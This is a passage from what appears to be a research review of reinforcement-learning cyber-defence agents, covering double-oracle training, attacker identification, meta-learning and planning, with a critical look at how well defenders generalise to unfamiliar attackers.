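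The payoffs settled after about four training runs per side, although approximate responses had removed the guarantee that they would. The starting pool made little difference. Three repetitions that started from hand-written strategies ended with defender payoffs between 87.27 and 88.69, and three that started from players that did nothing ended between 88.92 and 90.23.

The resulting mixture of defenders scored nearly the same against three active attack scripts (87.84, 88.16 and 87.91), while a defender that reset servers at random scored 67.12, 76.23 and 81.32. One hand-written defender beat the mixture against every script, scoring 93.01, 89.48 and 88.81. Preparing for the worst case can lower a defender's score against familiar attackers, here by up to about five points.

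The scripted attackers were in the starting pool, so they were not held out from training. Other runs started with players that did nothing, so their defenders had not trained on the scripts. Running those defenders against the scripts would have been a better test, but Eghtesad and colleagues report only the equilibrium payoffs for those runs.

*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) uses the double-oracle method to compare ways of training defenders. Empirical game-theoretic analysis means building a table of scores from simulations and studying it as a game. It suits network defense because nobody can write down a formula for how well one trained policy does against another.

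Palmer and colleagues made two changes aimed at the weak point of the method, the search for best responses. The first was to let several learning algorithms look for a response in each round. If one of them misses a strong attack, another may find it. The second was potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning by adding a bonus for progress. If φ(s) measures how much progress state s represents, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

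γφ(s′) − φ(s)

When a policy makes progress and then loses it, the bonuses cancel out or add up to a small loss, so an attacker can't collect points by repeatedly taking and losing the same machine, which Meijer's attacker did under some rewards. The bonus can speed up the search for the best policy without changing which policy is best.

Miles, a coauthor of the paper, had earlier reported results for BAE Systems' version of this approach with several response algorithms. He measured exploitability as the payoff of an attacker trained against the current defenders minus the payoff of the attacking side's current strategy.

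| Simulator | Method used to train the attacker | Exploitability at the start | Exploitability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

This test uses attackers from outside the pool, and the defenders clearly became harder to beat. However, true exploitability can't be negative, because the attacking side could always keep its current strategy and lose nothing. The figure of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the strategy it was supposed to improve on. Miles interprets a value of zero or less to mean that the attacker can't win. A more cautious reading is that PPO, which had found a much better attack at the start, could no longer find one, though a different algorithm or a longer search might.

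*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applied the double-oracle method to a simulation of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US critical infrastructure. The simulated network starts with 40% of its active machines compromised. The defender earns points for the useful work the machines complete and loses points for compromised machines and for its own actions, so the game is not zero-sum. The table gives the defender's average payoffs in a version where the attacker also has a zero-day exploit.

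| Defender | Against the double-oracle attacker | Against an attacker taking random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Double-oracle | −32.4 | −23.7 |
| Random actions | −73.2 | −62.1 |
| No defense | −108.4 | −68.1 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | −1,500.1 | −1,470.8 |

The double-oracle defender did best in both columns, but neither is a demanding test, because it had trained against the first attacker and the second has no strategy. The competing defenders were also weak. The scheduled defense, the closest of them to ordinary practice, did many times worse than doing nothing.

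In each game, the simulator drew the zero-day exploit from a known range of possible exploits. The defender trained on that range without being told which exploit the attacker had, so the exploit was only partly unfamiliar. It was a hidden attacker type, sampled from the same distribution in training and testing. A held-out test would use an exploit from outside the range.

Lanier and Vorobeychik also compared defenders that knew the exploit with defenders that did not. Those that knew it did better in every case, and the knowledge helped most when there were few possible exploits.

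### Larger networks and larger pools

Lanier and Vorobeychik's 2026 paper on scaling addresses the computation needed to train best responses in large networks. Their method, MetaDOAR, adds a controller that picks a few machines at each step (four in a network of 10,000), and the policy considers actions only on those. The table compares MetaDOAR with DOAR, the version of the double-oracle method used in CyGym, over two training runs each.

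| Machines | DOAR, average utility per machine | MetaDOAR, average utility per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
| 100 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

MetaDOAR had the higher average at every size, though with two runs the difference at ten machines means little. More importantly, these figures combine the attacker's and the defender's payoffs, so a higher number could come from a better attacker as easily as from a better defender. The experiment is good evidence that the double-oracle method can run on large networks, but it doesn't measure how well the defenders would handle an attacker from outside the pool.

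Filling in the table of scores is also expensive. With 14 attackers and 14 defenders, there are 196 pairs, and each pair needs many simulated games. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce the cost by simulating only some pairs and predicting the rest. They can do this safely because many pairs have no effect on the solution. If q_j is the probability that the attacking side uses attacker j, the expected score of defender i is

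Σ_j q_j u(i, j)

where u(i, j) is defender i's average score against attacker j. When q_j is zero, an error in u(i, j) makes no difference to this sum. The method therefore spends its simulations on pairs that the equilibrium is likely to use and whose scores are uncertain.

The team first tested the method on artificial games with known solutions. They measured exploitability, the most that either side could gain by changing its strategy, as a fraction of the range of payoffs. In one game, the method reached an exploitability of 0.024 by simulating 5% of the table in each round, compared with 0.113 when it chose pairs at random. Simulating the whole table took three times as many games and reached 0.036, though the difference from 0.024 could be due to chance. In a harder game about dividing soldiers among battlefields, simulating the whole table was better, at 0.045 compared with 0.082.

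On CyGym, the method also found the least exploitable solutions at the smallest budgets. But the team measured exploitability within a fixed pool of six attackers and six defenders, so the result shows how accurately the method solved the payoff table for that pool. Unlike Miles's figure, it does not show whether a newly trained attacker could beat the defenders.

A mixture of defenders can have zero exploitability within its pool and still lose badly to the first attacker trained against it. For example, the mixture calculated from McFadden and colleagues' scores has zero exploitability when B-line and Meander are the only attackers. That might mean little, because in Meijer's experiment a defender that coped with both of these scripted attackers did far worse against an attacker trained to beat it.

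## Identifying the attacker and choosing a response

A single policy trained on many attackers has to compromise between them. An alternative is to train one specialist for each attacker and add a selector that estimates which attacker is present and gives control to the matching specialist. The defender performs as well as that specialist if the estimate is right, but a wrong estimate lowers its performance by the chosen specialist's full transfer gap. If the attacker matches none of the specialists, there is no correct one to select.

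### Selectors in CAGE Challenge 2

Six of the competition entries that Kiely and colleagues evaluated had this two-part design. The selector works from the same noisy alerts as the specialists. As the organizers describe it, the selector identifies the attacker, and the chosen specialist then decides every action. They don't mention the selector changing its choice later.

Designers have built both learned and hand-written selectors. Foley, Hicks and colleagues used a learned controller in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The competition winner combined PPO specialists with a hand-written rule. Such a rule checks for signs of each script, so it depends on what its designer knows about the scripts. Kiely and colleagues do not give the winner's rule, but the winner's 1,982% loss against a half-speed Meander suggests that it could not recover from a wrong choice.

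Identifying the attacker gave the winner only a small advantage. The midpoints of its published intervals against B-line and Meander, at all three episode lengths, add up to about −54.6. The total for the second-placed entry, an ensemble that never identifies the attacker, is about −56.9. In 100-step episodes the two were almost equal, at −30.4 and −30.8.

How much a selector's mistakes cost depends on how badly each specialist handles the other attacker. If the selector chooses once per episode and is wrong with probability e, then

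expected loss = e × transfer gap

In McFadden and colleagues' cross-evaluation, the Meander specialist scores 60.0 points below the B-line specialist against B-line, while the generalist scores 21.2 points below it. A selector would therefore beat the generalist against B-line if it chose the wrong specialist less than 35% of the time. Against Meander, the limit is 42%. With margins this wide, even a mediocre selector can look good when the test includes only known attackers.

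### Copying the specialists into one policy

Farooq and Kunz (2025), in *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*, removed the separate selector. They trained a PPO specialist against each CAGE 2 script for 100,000 steps, then recorded 10,000 observation-action pairs from each specialist as it played against the attacker it had trained against. They shuffled the pairs together and trained a classifier to predict the action from the observation.

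The classifier outputs one of the 145 defensive actions and does not name the attacker. Any identification is implicit and starts afresh at every step, so the defender is never committed to an early guess. But the classifier can use only the evidence that remains in the current 52 bits. If the two specialists respond differently to the same observation, it has no further history to help it choose between them.

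Farooq and Kunz compared three such classifiers with selectors they set to misidentify the attacker at fixed rates. The table gives total scores against B-line and Meander, with 100 episodes against each.

| Defender | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −57.40 | −140.88 |
| Meander specialist | −58.83 | −122.96 |
| Selector, wrong 5% of the time | −50.40 | −117.60 |
| Selector, wrong 10% of the time | −52.30 | −123.10 |
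| Selector, wrong 15% of the time | −54.00 | −126.60 |
| Selector, wrong 20% of the time | −55.40 | −127.43 |
| Classifier, support vector machine | −52.92 | −124.61 |
| Classifier, ordinary neural network | −52.39 | −117.70 |
| Classifier, variational autoencoder | −50.40 | −110.90 |

The autoencoder version compresses each observation into 18 numbers before choosing an action. It had the best 100-step total and matched the most accurate selector over 50 steps. Extrapolating the trend in the selectors' 100-step scores to zero errors gives a total of about −115, so the autoencoder version seems to have done slightly better than perfect selection between the specialists it copied, though this could be chance. Farooq and Kunz found no statistically significant difference between the autoencoder version and the B-line specialist when the attacker was B-line.

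Misidentifying the attacker had little effect on the score in this experiment. Raising the error rate from 5% to 20% lowered the score by 9.8 points over 100 steps, whereas the same change would lower it by about 15.5 points with McFadden and colleagues' specialists. Retraining a specialist on the other script worked badly by comparison, with 100-step totals of −151.33 and −198.75, because the defender lost what it had learned about its original attacker. However, the classifiers learned from specialists for both scripts, so none of these results measures performance against a held-out attacker.

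### A belief over attackers

A selector can keep a probability for each attacker instead of making a single guess. Let b(A) be the current probability that the attacker is A, and let h be the history of observations and defensive actions so far. When a new observation o arrives, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

b′(A) = b(A) P(o | h, A) / Σ_A′ b(A′) P(o | h, A′)

P(o | h, A) is the probability of seeing o after history h if A is the attacker. The history includes the defender's own actions because they affect what it sees. For example, a machine the defender has just restored should show no old exploit.

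Suppose the defender sorts each early time step into one of three kinds. The probabilities are invented and, for simplicity, stay the same at every step.

| What the defender sees (invented probabilities) | B-line | Meander | Meander that idles half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert on a user machine | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| New alert on a server | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No new alert | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

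A defender whose only known attackers are B-line and Meander can tell the two scripts apart after three or four observations. It starts by giving each a probability of 50%. A user alert is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 times as likely under B-line as under Meander, so one such alert lowers the probability of B-line to 27%. A second lowers it to 12% and a third to 5%. If the first user alert is instead followed by a quiet step and two server alerts, the odds in favor of B-line become 0.375 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%.

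Now suppose the attacker is the idling Meander, and ten steps produce four user alerts, six quiet steps and no server alerts. The odds in favor of B-line are 0.375⁴ × 4⁶, or about 81 to 1. The defender therefore assigns B-line a 99% probability, and more steps like these would raise it further.

The mistake happens because Bayes' rule compares the listed attackers only with one another. Neither B-line nor Meander fits the evidence well. B-line would produce no server alert in ten steps only 3% of the time, and Meander would produce six or more quiet steps about once in 7,000 tries. Dividing by the sum in the formula removes how poorly both fit and leaves only that B-line fits better than Meander. A selector of this kind could make the error that King and colleagues saw in the competition winner, although the winner used a rule rather than these probabilities.

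### An unknown attacker and a cautious fallback

One remedy is to add "unknown attacker" to the list. It needs its own probabilities, and a simple choice is to treat every possible mix of the three kinds of step as equally likely. If n is the number of steps so far, of which u brought user alerts, s brought server alerts and q were quiet, the probability of a particular sequence is then

P(sequence | unknown) = 2 × u! × s! × q! / (n + 2)!

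If the unknown attacker starts with a probability of 10% and the two scripts with 45% each, then after the same ten steps the probability of B-line is 67% instead of 99%, and the probability of an unknown attacker is 32%. If the pattern continues for another ten steps, the probability of an unknown attacker rises to 87%.

The defender also needs a way to respond while it is unsure which attacker it faces. It could use a generalist until the probability of one known attacker exceeds 90%. Under this rule, with only two attackers on its list, the defender in the example would have switched to the B-line specialist by step ten, whereas adding the unknown option would make it keep the generalist throughout. Adding that option also slows recognition of familiar attackers. The four observations that made B-line 93% likely without it make B-line only 84% likely with it, so the defender would have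 to wait longer before using the B-line specialist.

A fallback can help even when both candidates are known. If the defender must commit to one policy π for a whole episode, it should choose the one that maximizes

Σ_A b(A) J(π, A)

With McFadden and colleagues' scores, the Meander specialist is best when the probability of B-line is below 32%, the generalist is best between 32% and 54%, and the B-line specialist is best above 54%. The same calculation cannot include an unknown attacker, because nobody has a score for it. A designer has to assume a score or choose the policy with the best worst case. King and colleagues' test gives some support for using a generalist against unknown attackers, since their single policy trained on both scripts remained effective against slower attackers.

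### An attacker that changes strategy

The attacker may also change strategy during an episode, as RedSwitch does when it switches from Meander to B-line. A selector that decides only once, at the start, would choose the Meander specialist against RedSwitch and keep using it after the switch.

Even a belief that updates at every step can react slowly, because new evidence must first outweigh the evidence for the old strategy. With the invented probabilities above, ten user alerts in a row put the odds at about 18,000 to 1 in favor of Meander. If the attacker then switches to B-line and the defender sees alternating server alerts and quiet steps, it needs eight of these observations before B-line becomes the more likely explanation. If the defender assumes a 2% chance of a switch at every step, it needs only three, because the probability it assigns to B-line can no longer fall close to zero.

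In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) used a defender that can switch policies at every step. A behavior tree checks whether the current policy still suits the attacker's movements and replaces it if not. The chosen policy then determines whether the defender investigates, deploys a decoy, or cleans a machine.

The team added an out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm when the network behaves in a way not seen in the detector's training data. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each script, storing the observation before each step, the defender's action and the observation that followed. Given an observation and an action, the resulting model lists every observation that followed them in the recordings. The detector raises an alarm if the actual next observation is missing from the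 list or was too rare in the recordings.

In ordinary episodes against the script it had trained on, the detector raised false alarms in 15 of 1,000 episodes with Meander and 1 of 1,000 with B-line. This was at the most lenient setting, which accepts any transition seen at least once. When the team required a transition to have a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, the detector flagged all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B-line ones. If that probability is a share of the million recorded transitions, the stricter setting rejects any transition seen fewer than ten times, and most episodes contain at least one of these.

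When RedSwitch changed from Meander to B-line, the detector raised an alarm at the next step. The defender used that step to restore the affected machine and changed to its B-line policy one step later. The restore was necessary because the network was otherwise already in a state that the B-line policy had not been trained on, and unfamiliar transitions continued after the change of policy. Restoring the machine first reduced these transitions to between zero and two per episode.

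The team then removed the B-line policy and its detector, which made B-line an unknown attacker. The remaining detector still flagged the switch promptly, but each episode had many more unfamiliar transitions because the defender had no suitable policy to adopt. Samaddar and colleagues intend for human experts to handle such cases. They report unfamiliar transitions but not scores for the switching experiments, so the results do not show how much damage early detection prevented.

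An attacker that merely slows down might escape this detector, which examines one transition at a time. A single quiet step is normal against Meander, whose actions do not always trigger an alert. Only a detector with memory could notice that an idling Meander produces too many quiet steps in a row or over a longer period. The team did not test a slower attacker, so this is an inference from the design.

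A selector can also choose again on a fixed schedule. The manager in Galinkin and colleagues' hierarchical defender does this, but that defender won about as many games as a single policy.

### Working out what the attacker just did

Knowing the attacker's script is useful partly because it helps the defender predict the next target. A defender could try to infer the attacker's actions directly. In 2026, Samaddar and colleagues extended the behavior-tree defender with neural networks that infer the attacker's most recent action from two consecutive observations and the defender's own action.

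The method trains two networks together. One takes the observations before and after a step and produces a short numerical code for whatever the attacker did. The other reconstructs the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and that code, so the code has to capture changes that the defender's action doesn't account for. A third network learns to reproduce the code, and a fourth translates it into an action, a target machine and a subnet.

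The translation needs examples labeled with the attacker's true actions. The team took these from the simulator, but a real defender would not have them. They trained a separate model on each script, using 10,000 steps of play, and tested the models on RedSwitch without further training. The last column of the table shows the number of steps, out of 10,000, in which the attacker had privileged access.

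| Attacker | Correct machine | Correct subnet | Steps with privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.28% | 99.82% | 903 |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% | 82 |
| RedSwitch | 83.83% | 95.85% | 724 |

The predictions were most accurate against B-line, which was also the attacker that did best against the defender. B-line's direct route is easy to predict, but a defender still has to block it in time. The defender did not use the predictions to choose its actions, so the experiment did not test whether they would help. Samaddar and colleagues leave training a defender on the predictions to future work.

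Testing that would require the same defender with and without the predictions:

value of prediction = J(defender with predictions, A) − J(defender without them, A)

An accurate prediction is useful only if it changes the defender's action and arrives early enough. To place a decoy in time, for example, the defender needs to know the target at least one step ahead. Recognizing the attacker's last action helps only if the defender also has a good model of what usually comes next. That model can be wrong for a held-out attacker even when the defender recognizes the last action correctly.

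### Predicting the attacker's target

A defender can look further ahead by inferring the attacker's goal. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) that a network given a few of an agent's past episodes in a simple grid world could predict which object the agent would seek next. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and want.

Swaby, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence*, adapted the method to computer networks of different sizes. In their simulations, three valuable machines change location every episode, as if their users had moved to other desks. Each attacker has a fixed preference among the three users and takes the shortest path to its chosen target. The defender is a script that cleans infected machines near the valuable ones and otherwise scans for hidden infections.

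The team generated 1,000 attackers with different preferences and tested the model on 200 it had not seen. The model was given up to four past episodes of an attacker's behavior, then predicted the attacker's target and path from the first two time steps of a new episode. With four past episodes, its F1 score for the target was 0.69, where 1 would mean no missed or mistaken targets. A version with a more conventional output layer scored less than a tenth of that.

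Only three machines are valuable in any one episode. If the model can see which three, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and 0.69 is a more modest achievement than Swaby and colleagues suggest. They regard it as strong because the test networks contained 60 possible targets. The model made more mistakes in networks with more branches, but not consistently more in larger ones.

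The team scored path predictions by how far the predicted probabilities would have to move through the network to match the true path, as a fraction of the worst possible error. On the largest network, with 90 machines, and over the longest prediction horizon, about 80% of the predictions picked out a distinct path, with an average error of 0.08. The rest spread their probability over routes to every valuable machine, which gives the defender little help in deciding which machines to protect but does show that the model is uncertain.

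The unseen attackers had new preferences but followed the same kind of script as the training attackers, and none had a reason to hide its target. Swaby and colleagues also switched off the part of the model designed to track an attacker's beliefs during the current episode, so the test mainly shows that the model can learn preferences from past behavior. They tested only the model's predictions and did not give them to a defender.

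### Attackers that mislead the estimate

An attacker that knows the defender is trying to identify it can act to mislead the defender. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this problem as a game in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its actions, assuming that the agent simply pursues that goal. In the game, the attacker knows its own goal θ, and the defender must infer θ while protecting the network.

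If the attacker takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = π_A(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_A(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

where π_A(a | s, θ) is the probability that an attacker with goal θ takes that action. The defender does not know π_A, and the attacker can choose it with the defender's inference in mind. If the attacker acts the same way whatever its goal, the formula leaves the belief unchanged. A defender that assumes an honest attacker can do worse than learn nothing. Suppose it expects a thief to approach the payment database 80% of the time and a saboteur to do so 20% of the time. A saboteur that makes one feint toward the database moves the defender's belief in a thief from 50% to 80%.

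Zhang and colleagues remove the need to know π_A by solving a second, related game. In that game, the attacker chooses its goal at the start and receives an extra payoff that depends on the choice. For each possible goal, the defender keeps a number in place of a probability and updates it from the actions and states it observes. The resulting strategy is also an equilibrium strategy for the defender in the original game, so it accounts for deception.

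The team tested an approximate version on randomly generated attack graphs with six to ten points. These graphs map the steps an intruder can take and what each step makes possible. Attackers earned less against this defender than against one that inferred a goal from past behavior and then treated it as fixed. Unlike the prediction experiments, this result is direct evidence of better defense. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attacker must eventually stop pretending and pursue its real goal, which reveals it.

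The result depends on conditions that CAGE defenders lack. Both players see the true state of the network and each other's past actions, and the defender knows the full list of possible goals and the initial probability of each. An attacker with a goal not on the list would pose the same problem as the idling Meander. Noisy alerts would also make a deceptive attacker harder to identify.

In CAGE 2, an attacker could fool a selector that commits after the first few steps by imitating Meander for those steps and then heading for the operational server as B-line does. RedSwitch makes a similar switch, but at a random time and without trying to deceive. If the selector keeps revising its choice, the attacker has to keep imitating Meander, which delays its attack.

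## Meta-learning and adaptation after training

A defender that recognizes an unfamiliar attacker may still have no policy that stops it, and must then change its behavior before the attacker finishes. Meta-learning prepares a policy for this. Ordinary training on many attackers optimizes a policy's average score, whereas meta-learning optimizes the score it will reach after a little practice against whichever attacker it faces.

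### How MAML works

The standard example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Let θ be the policy's weights and J(θ, A) its average score against attacker A. MAML alternates between two updates. The inner update practices against one attacker, starting from the shared weights:

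θ_A = θ + α ∇J(θ, A)

The outer update then changes the shared weights so that the practiced policies would have done better:

θ ← θ + β ∇_θ [average over attackers of J(θ_A, A)]

Here α and β are the step sizes. The outer update depends on how each θ_A changes with θ, so computing it requires differentiating through the inner gradient step.

A policy with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose θ is the share of its effort that a defender spends on the servers, with the rest going to user machines, and that the scores follow these invented formulas:

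J(θ, B-line) = −400(θ − 0.9)²

J(θ, Meander) = −100(θ − 0.4)²

The best setting is 0.9 against B-line and 0.4 against Meander. Ordinary training on both attackers settles at 0.8, where the two gradients (+80 and −80) cancel. If MAML starts from there with α = 0.001 and β = 0.005, one full update goes as follows:

1. Practice against B-line moves the setting from 0.8 to 0.88. Practice against Meander moves it from 0.8 to 0.72.
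2. At these new settings, the gradients are +16 for B-line and −64 for Meander.
3. Only part of any change in the starting point survives practice: 20% against B-line and 80% against Meander. Multiplying by these shares gives +3.2 and −51.2, which average −24.
4. The outer update moves the shared setting to 0.8 − 0.005 × 24 = 0.68.

Further updates bring the setting to 0.5, close to Meander's best setting, because practice corrects mistakes against B-line quickly and mistakes against Meander slowly. The table compares the two starting points before and after one practice update.

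| Starting point (invented scores) | B-line, before | Meander, before | Average, before | B-line, after | Meander, after | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, θ = 0.8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | −0.2 | −10.2 | −5.2 |
| MAML, θ = 0.5 | −64 | −1 | −32.5 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

MAML has the better average score after practice but a much worse one before it. Its objective does not count the score during practice, which is a problem on a network under attack, though not in a simulator.

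### Adapting through memory or retraining

A recurrent policy can adapt without changing its weights. In the method called RL², the policy carries a memory h from step to step and updates it with the latest observation o, its own last action a and the reward r:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Training exposes the network to many attackers, so it learns how to respond based on what is in its memory. This memory resembles a selector's belief over attackers, except that nobody writes down the list of attackers or their probabilities.

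A recurrent policy can adapt within an episode, but MAML's policy-gradient update has to wait for complete episodes, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. An unopposed B-line attacker reaches the operational server in about 15 steps, so an update at the end of a 100-step episode could help only against the next intrusion.

It is less clear which method copes better with attackers unlike those in training. According to the tutorial, RL² should struggle there because it learns how to adapt from the training tasks, whereas MAML's gradient update can in principle learn any task. But *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the opposite result on simulated robots. On tasks outside the training distribution, RL² scored about −150 almost from the beginning, while MAML never did better than −400. RL² also learned very little on several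 complex tasks it had trained on. None of these tasks involved an opponent.

Ordinary fine-tuning continues training from a policy that was not prepared to adapt quickly. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* retrains KEEP this way, relying on a copy of the attacker in the simulator. A defender facing a real intruder has no such copy to train against.

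Ondřej and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches on programs that attack networks. When network addresses changed, MAML recovered only part of the lost performance. Attackers built on pretrained language models succeeded most often, though they needed more computation and sometimes repeated invalid actions. The researchers changed addresses rather than opponents, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about defenders.

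### A meta-learned moving target defense

In October 2022, Li and Zheng presented a meta-learned defender in *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks*. A moving target defense keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker cannot prepare for it. In their simulation, a web system has four configurations, each combining one of two programming languages with a protected or unprotected database. At each step, the defender picks the next configuration and is penalized for switching, while the attacker picks a configuration to attack. The attack fails if the attacker guesses wrong. Otherwise, its probability of success and the damage it does depend on the attacker and the configuration.

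The success rates and damage values for the two test attackers come from public vulnerability records. The Mainstream Hacker can exploit many weaknesses but does moderate damage, while the Database Hacker can exploit only a few but does severe damage. Both know the defender's switching probabilities and choose the most damaging target, so they are harder opponents than fixed scripts.

Li and Zheng trained the defender with Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that does not take a gradient through a gradient. Reptile trains the defender against each attacker for several updates, then moves the shared weights toward the resulting weights. With a single update per attacker, this would be equivalent to ordinary training. In the example above, the trained settings of 0.88 and 0.72 average back to 0.8. Training took 100 rounds, with 20 attackers per round and 10 updates per attacker. During the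 test, the defender adapted over the first 100 of 1,000 time steps.

The team trained two versions and tested neither against an attacker from outside its training distribution. The "white-box" version was trained against the two test attackers and variants of them that chose targets at random. The "black-box" version was trained against attackers with randomly drawn success rates and damage. Its training probably never included the exact test attackers, but it covered a range that they fell within, and it included their way of choosing targets.

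Both meta-learned defenders did almost as well against the Mainstream Hacker as a defender trained specifically on that attacker. The specialized defender did badly against the Database Hacker, and both meta-learned defenders lost much less. Adapting a trained meta-policy was also about ten times faster than training one from scratch to provide similar protection.

The results give less support to meta-learning than to training on varied attackers. Li and Zheng did not test a generalist trained without meta-learning, and against the Mainstream Hacker the meta-policy was already close to optimal before it adapted. Adaptation mattered more against the Database Hacker, but the defender only had to learn to stay in one of the two configurations with a protected database, where that attacker can do no harm.

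The defender also gets unusually good feedback. It learns at the end of every step whether the system was compromised, and it repairs any damage before the next step. A CAGE defender never learns this for certain, and an intrusion it misses continues to spread.

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) extends the approach to harder opponents in another area of security, federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and some may try to corrupt it. The defense trains in advance on simulated attacks, including strong ones learned by reinforcement learning, and then adapts online.

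### A meta-learned rule for resetting accounts

*Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy* (Ge, Li and Zhu, 2023) applies meta-learning to a single number, a trust threshold. Zero-trust security gives no account automatic trust, even inside the network. The paper's defender watches an account that an attacker may have taken over and estimates the probability that a legitimate user still controls it. When this trust score falls below the threshold, the defender resets the account. The sensors detect 90% of hostile behavior and raise a false alarm on 10% of legitimate behavior.

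Meta-learning sets the starting threshold, and one gradient update then adjusts it to the new attacker. To estimate the gradient, the defender simulates a higher and a lower threshold and compares their costs. This takes no live practice, but the simulation needs the new attacker's parameters, such as how likely the attacker is to stay in the account undetected. A real defender would have to estimate these during the incident.

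In one experiment, Ge and colleagues varied the attacker's stealth and drew test attackers from the same distribution as the training attackers. Across five such distributions, the adapted threshold reduced the defender's cost by 0.2% to 6.5% compared with a fixed threshold suited to the average attacker. The largest reduction was from 31.10 to 29.08. The update is small by design. With the team's step size of 0.005, a gradient of 10 moves the threshold by 0.05.

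The team also estimated a distribution of stealth from the number of techniques recorded for each real attack group. The table gives average costs, so lower is better. The robust threshold comes from training for the worst mix of attackers instead of the average one.

| Mix of attackers | Fixed threshold for the average attacker | Meta-learned, then adapted | Robust, then adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
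| Estimated from real groups | 28.89 | 27.89 | 32.11 |
| Worst case | 36.18 | 33.75 | 32.48 |

The worst-case row is the closest this study comes to testing an unfamiliar attacker. The mix of stealth levels changes, but the attackers have no new actions or goals. Meta-learning still beat the fixed threshold there. The robust threshold did slightly better than meta-learning, with a cost 1.27 lower, but its cost on the ordinary mix was 4.22 higher. It would therefore be the better choice only if the worst mix applied more than about 77% of the time.

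The fixed threshold is close to a plain generalist, so this comparison is better than Li and Zheng's. But Ge and colleagues do not report the cost of the meta-learned threshold before its update, so the saving could come from a better starting point, the adaptation, or both.

### What practice costs

For a defender, every practice episode against a new attacker is a real intrusion. Suppose the defender in the invented MAML example needs ten episodes to estimate its practice update. During those episodes, the MAML policy scores 22.5 points lower per episode than the generalist would, a total shortfall of 225 points. After the update, the adapted policy scores 8.4 points higher per episode than a generalist that never adapts, so the attacker would have to return 27 more times, without changing, for the defender to make up the shortfall. If the generalist also practiced, the advantage would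 fall to 3.6 points and the attacker would have to return 63 more times.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) gives a more realistic picture of how long training takes, because its defender trained directly on a small network of eight virtual hosts running real software, with emulated users and attackers. The defender acts every five seconds, and an episode of 100 steps takes about eight minutes, so the three-day training limit allows roughly 500 episodes. At the same pace, the 500,000 steps that *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* used for each defender would take 29 days of continuous attack.

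To learn from so few episodes, the defender builds a model of the network and trains mostly inside it. The model separates changes caused by the defender, ordinary users and the attacker. A recurrent network infers the attacker's type from recent observations, so the defender can plan for that type. Du and Kiekintveld report that this defender had about half the loss of two standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same amount of computation.

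This is good evidence that a defender can learn with less interaction, but not that it can adapt to a new attacker. The study used two scripted attackers. The Avoidant attacker abandons a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the Enticed attacker tolerates suspicious signs when the target is valuable. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly leave out attackers that learn from the defender. Exploration also disrupts users, since isolating a machine cuts them off and rebooting it ends their sessions.

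The reward is another difficulty. In the same experiment, the defender loses points when the attacker compromises a machine, gains more privileges or steals data, none of which the defender can observe directly. The test software can calculate the reward because it tracks the attacker's actions. In a real incident, investigators may not establish what the attacker took until long afterwards, if ever. A defender that learned only from visible signs, such as alerts, could come to treat an intruder who triggers few of them as harmless.

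The attacker can also change again once the defender has adapted. It could even behave misleadingly during the practice period, much as an attacker can mislead a selector about its goal. Fast adaptation therefore carries its own risk, because an attacker can easily steer a defender that changes its policy after a few episodes.

### Planning with a simulator during the incident

If a defender has a simulator that behaves like the network and the attacker, it can test possible responses there before each action instead of practicing on real intrusions. Changing the simulator changes the defender's behavior at once, without retraining a policy.

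In their 2024 paper on optimal strategies for CAGE 2, Hammar and colleagues built such a planner, called C-POMCP. At each step it does three things:

1. It maintains a large set of guesses about the hidden state of the network, including which attacker is present. It moves each guess forward in the simulator and favors those that would explain the latest alerts. This technique is called particle filtering.
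2. It uses a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which others, to discard pointless actions. For example, it does not consider placing a decoy that is already running or cleaning a machine it believes to be safe. This shrinks the search by 90% to 95%.
3. It simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It then takes the action with the best average result.

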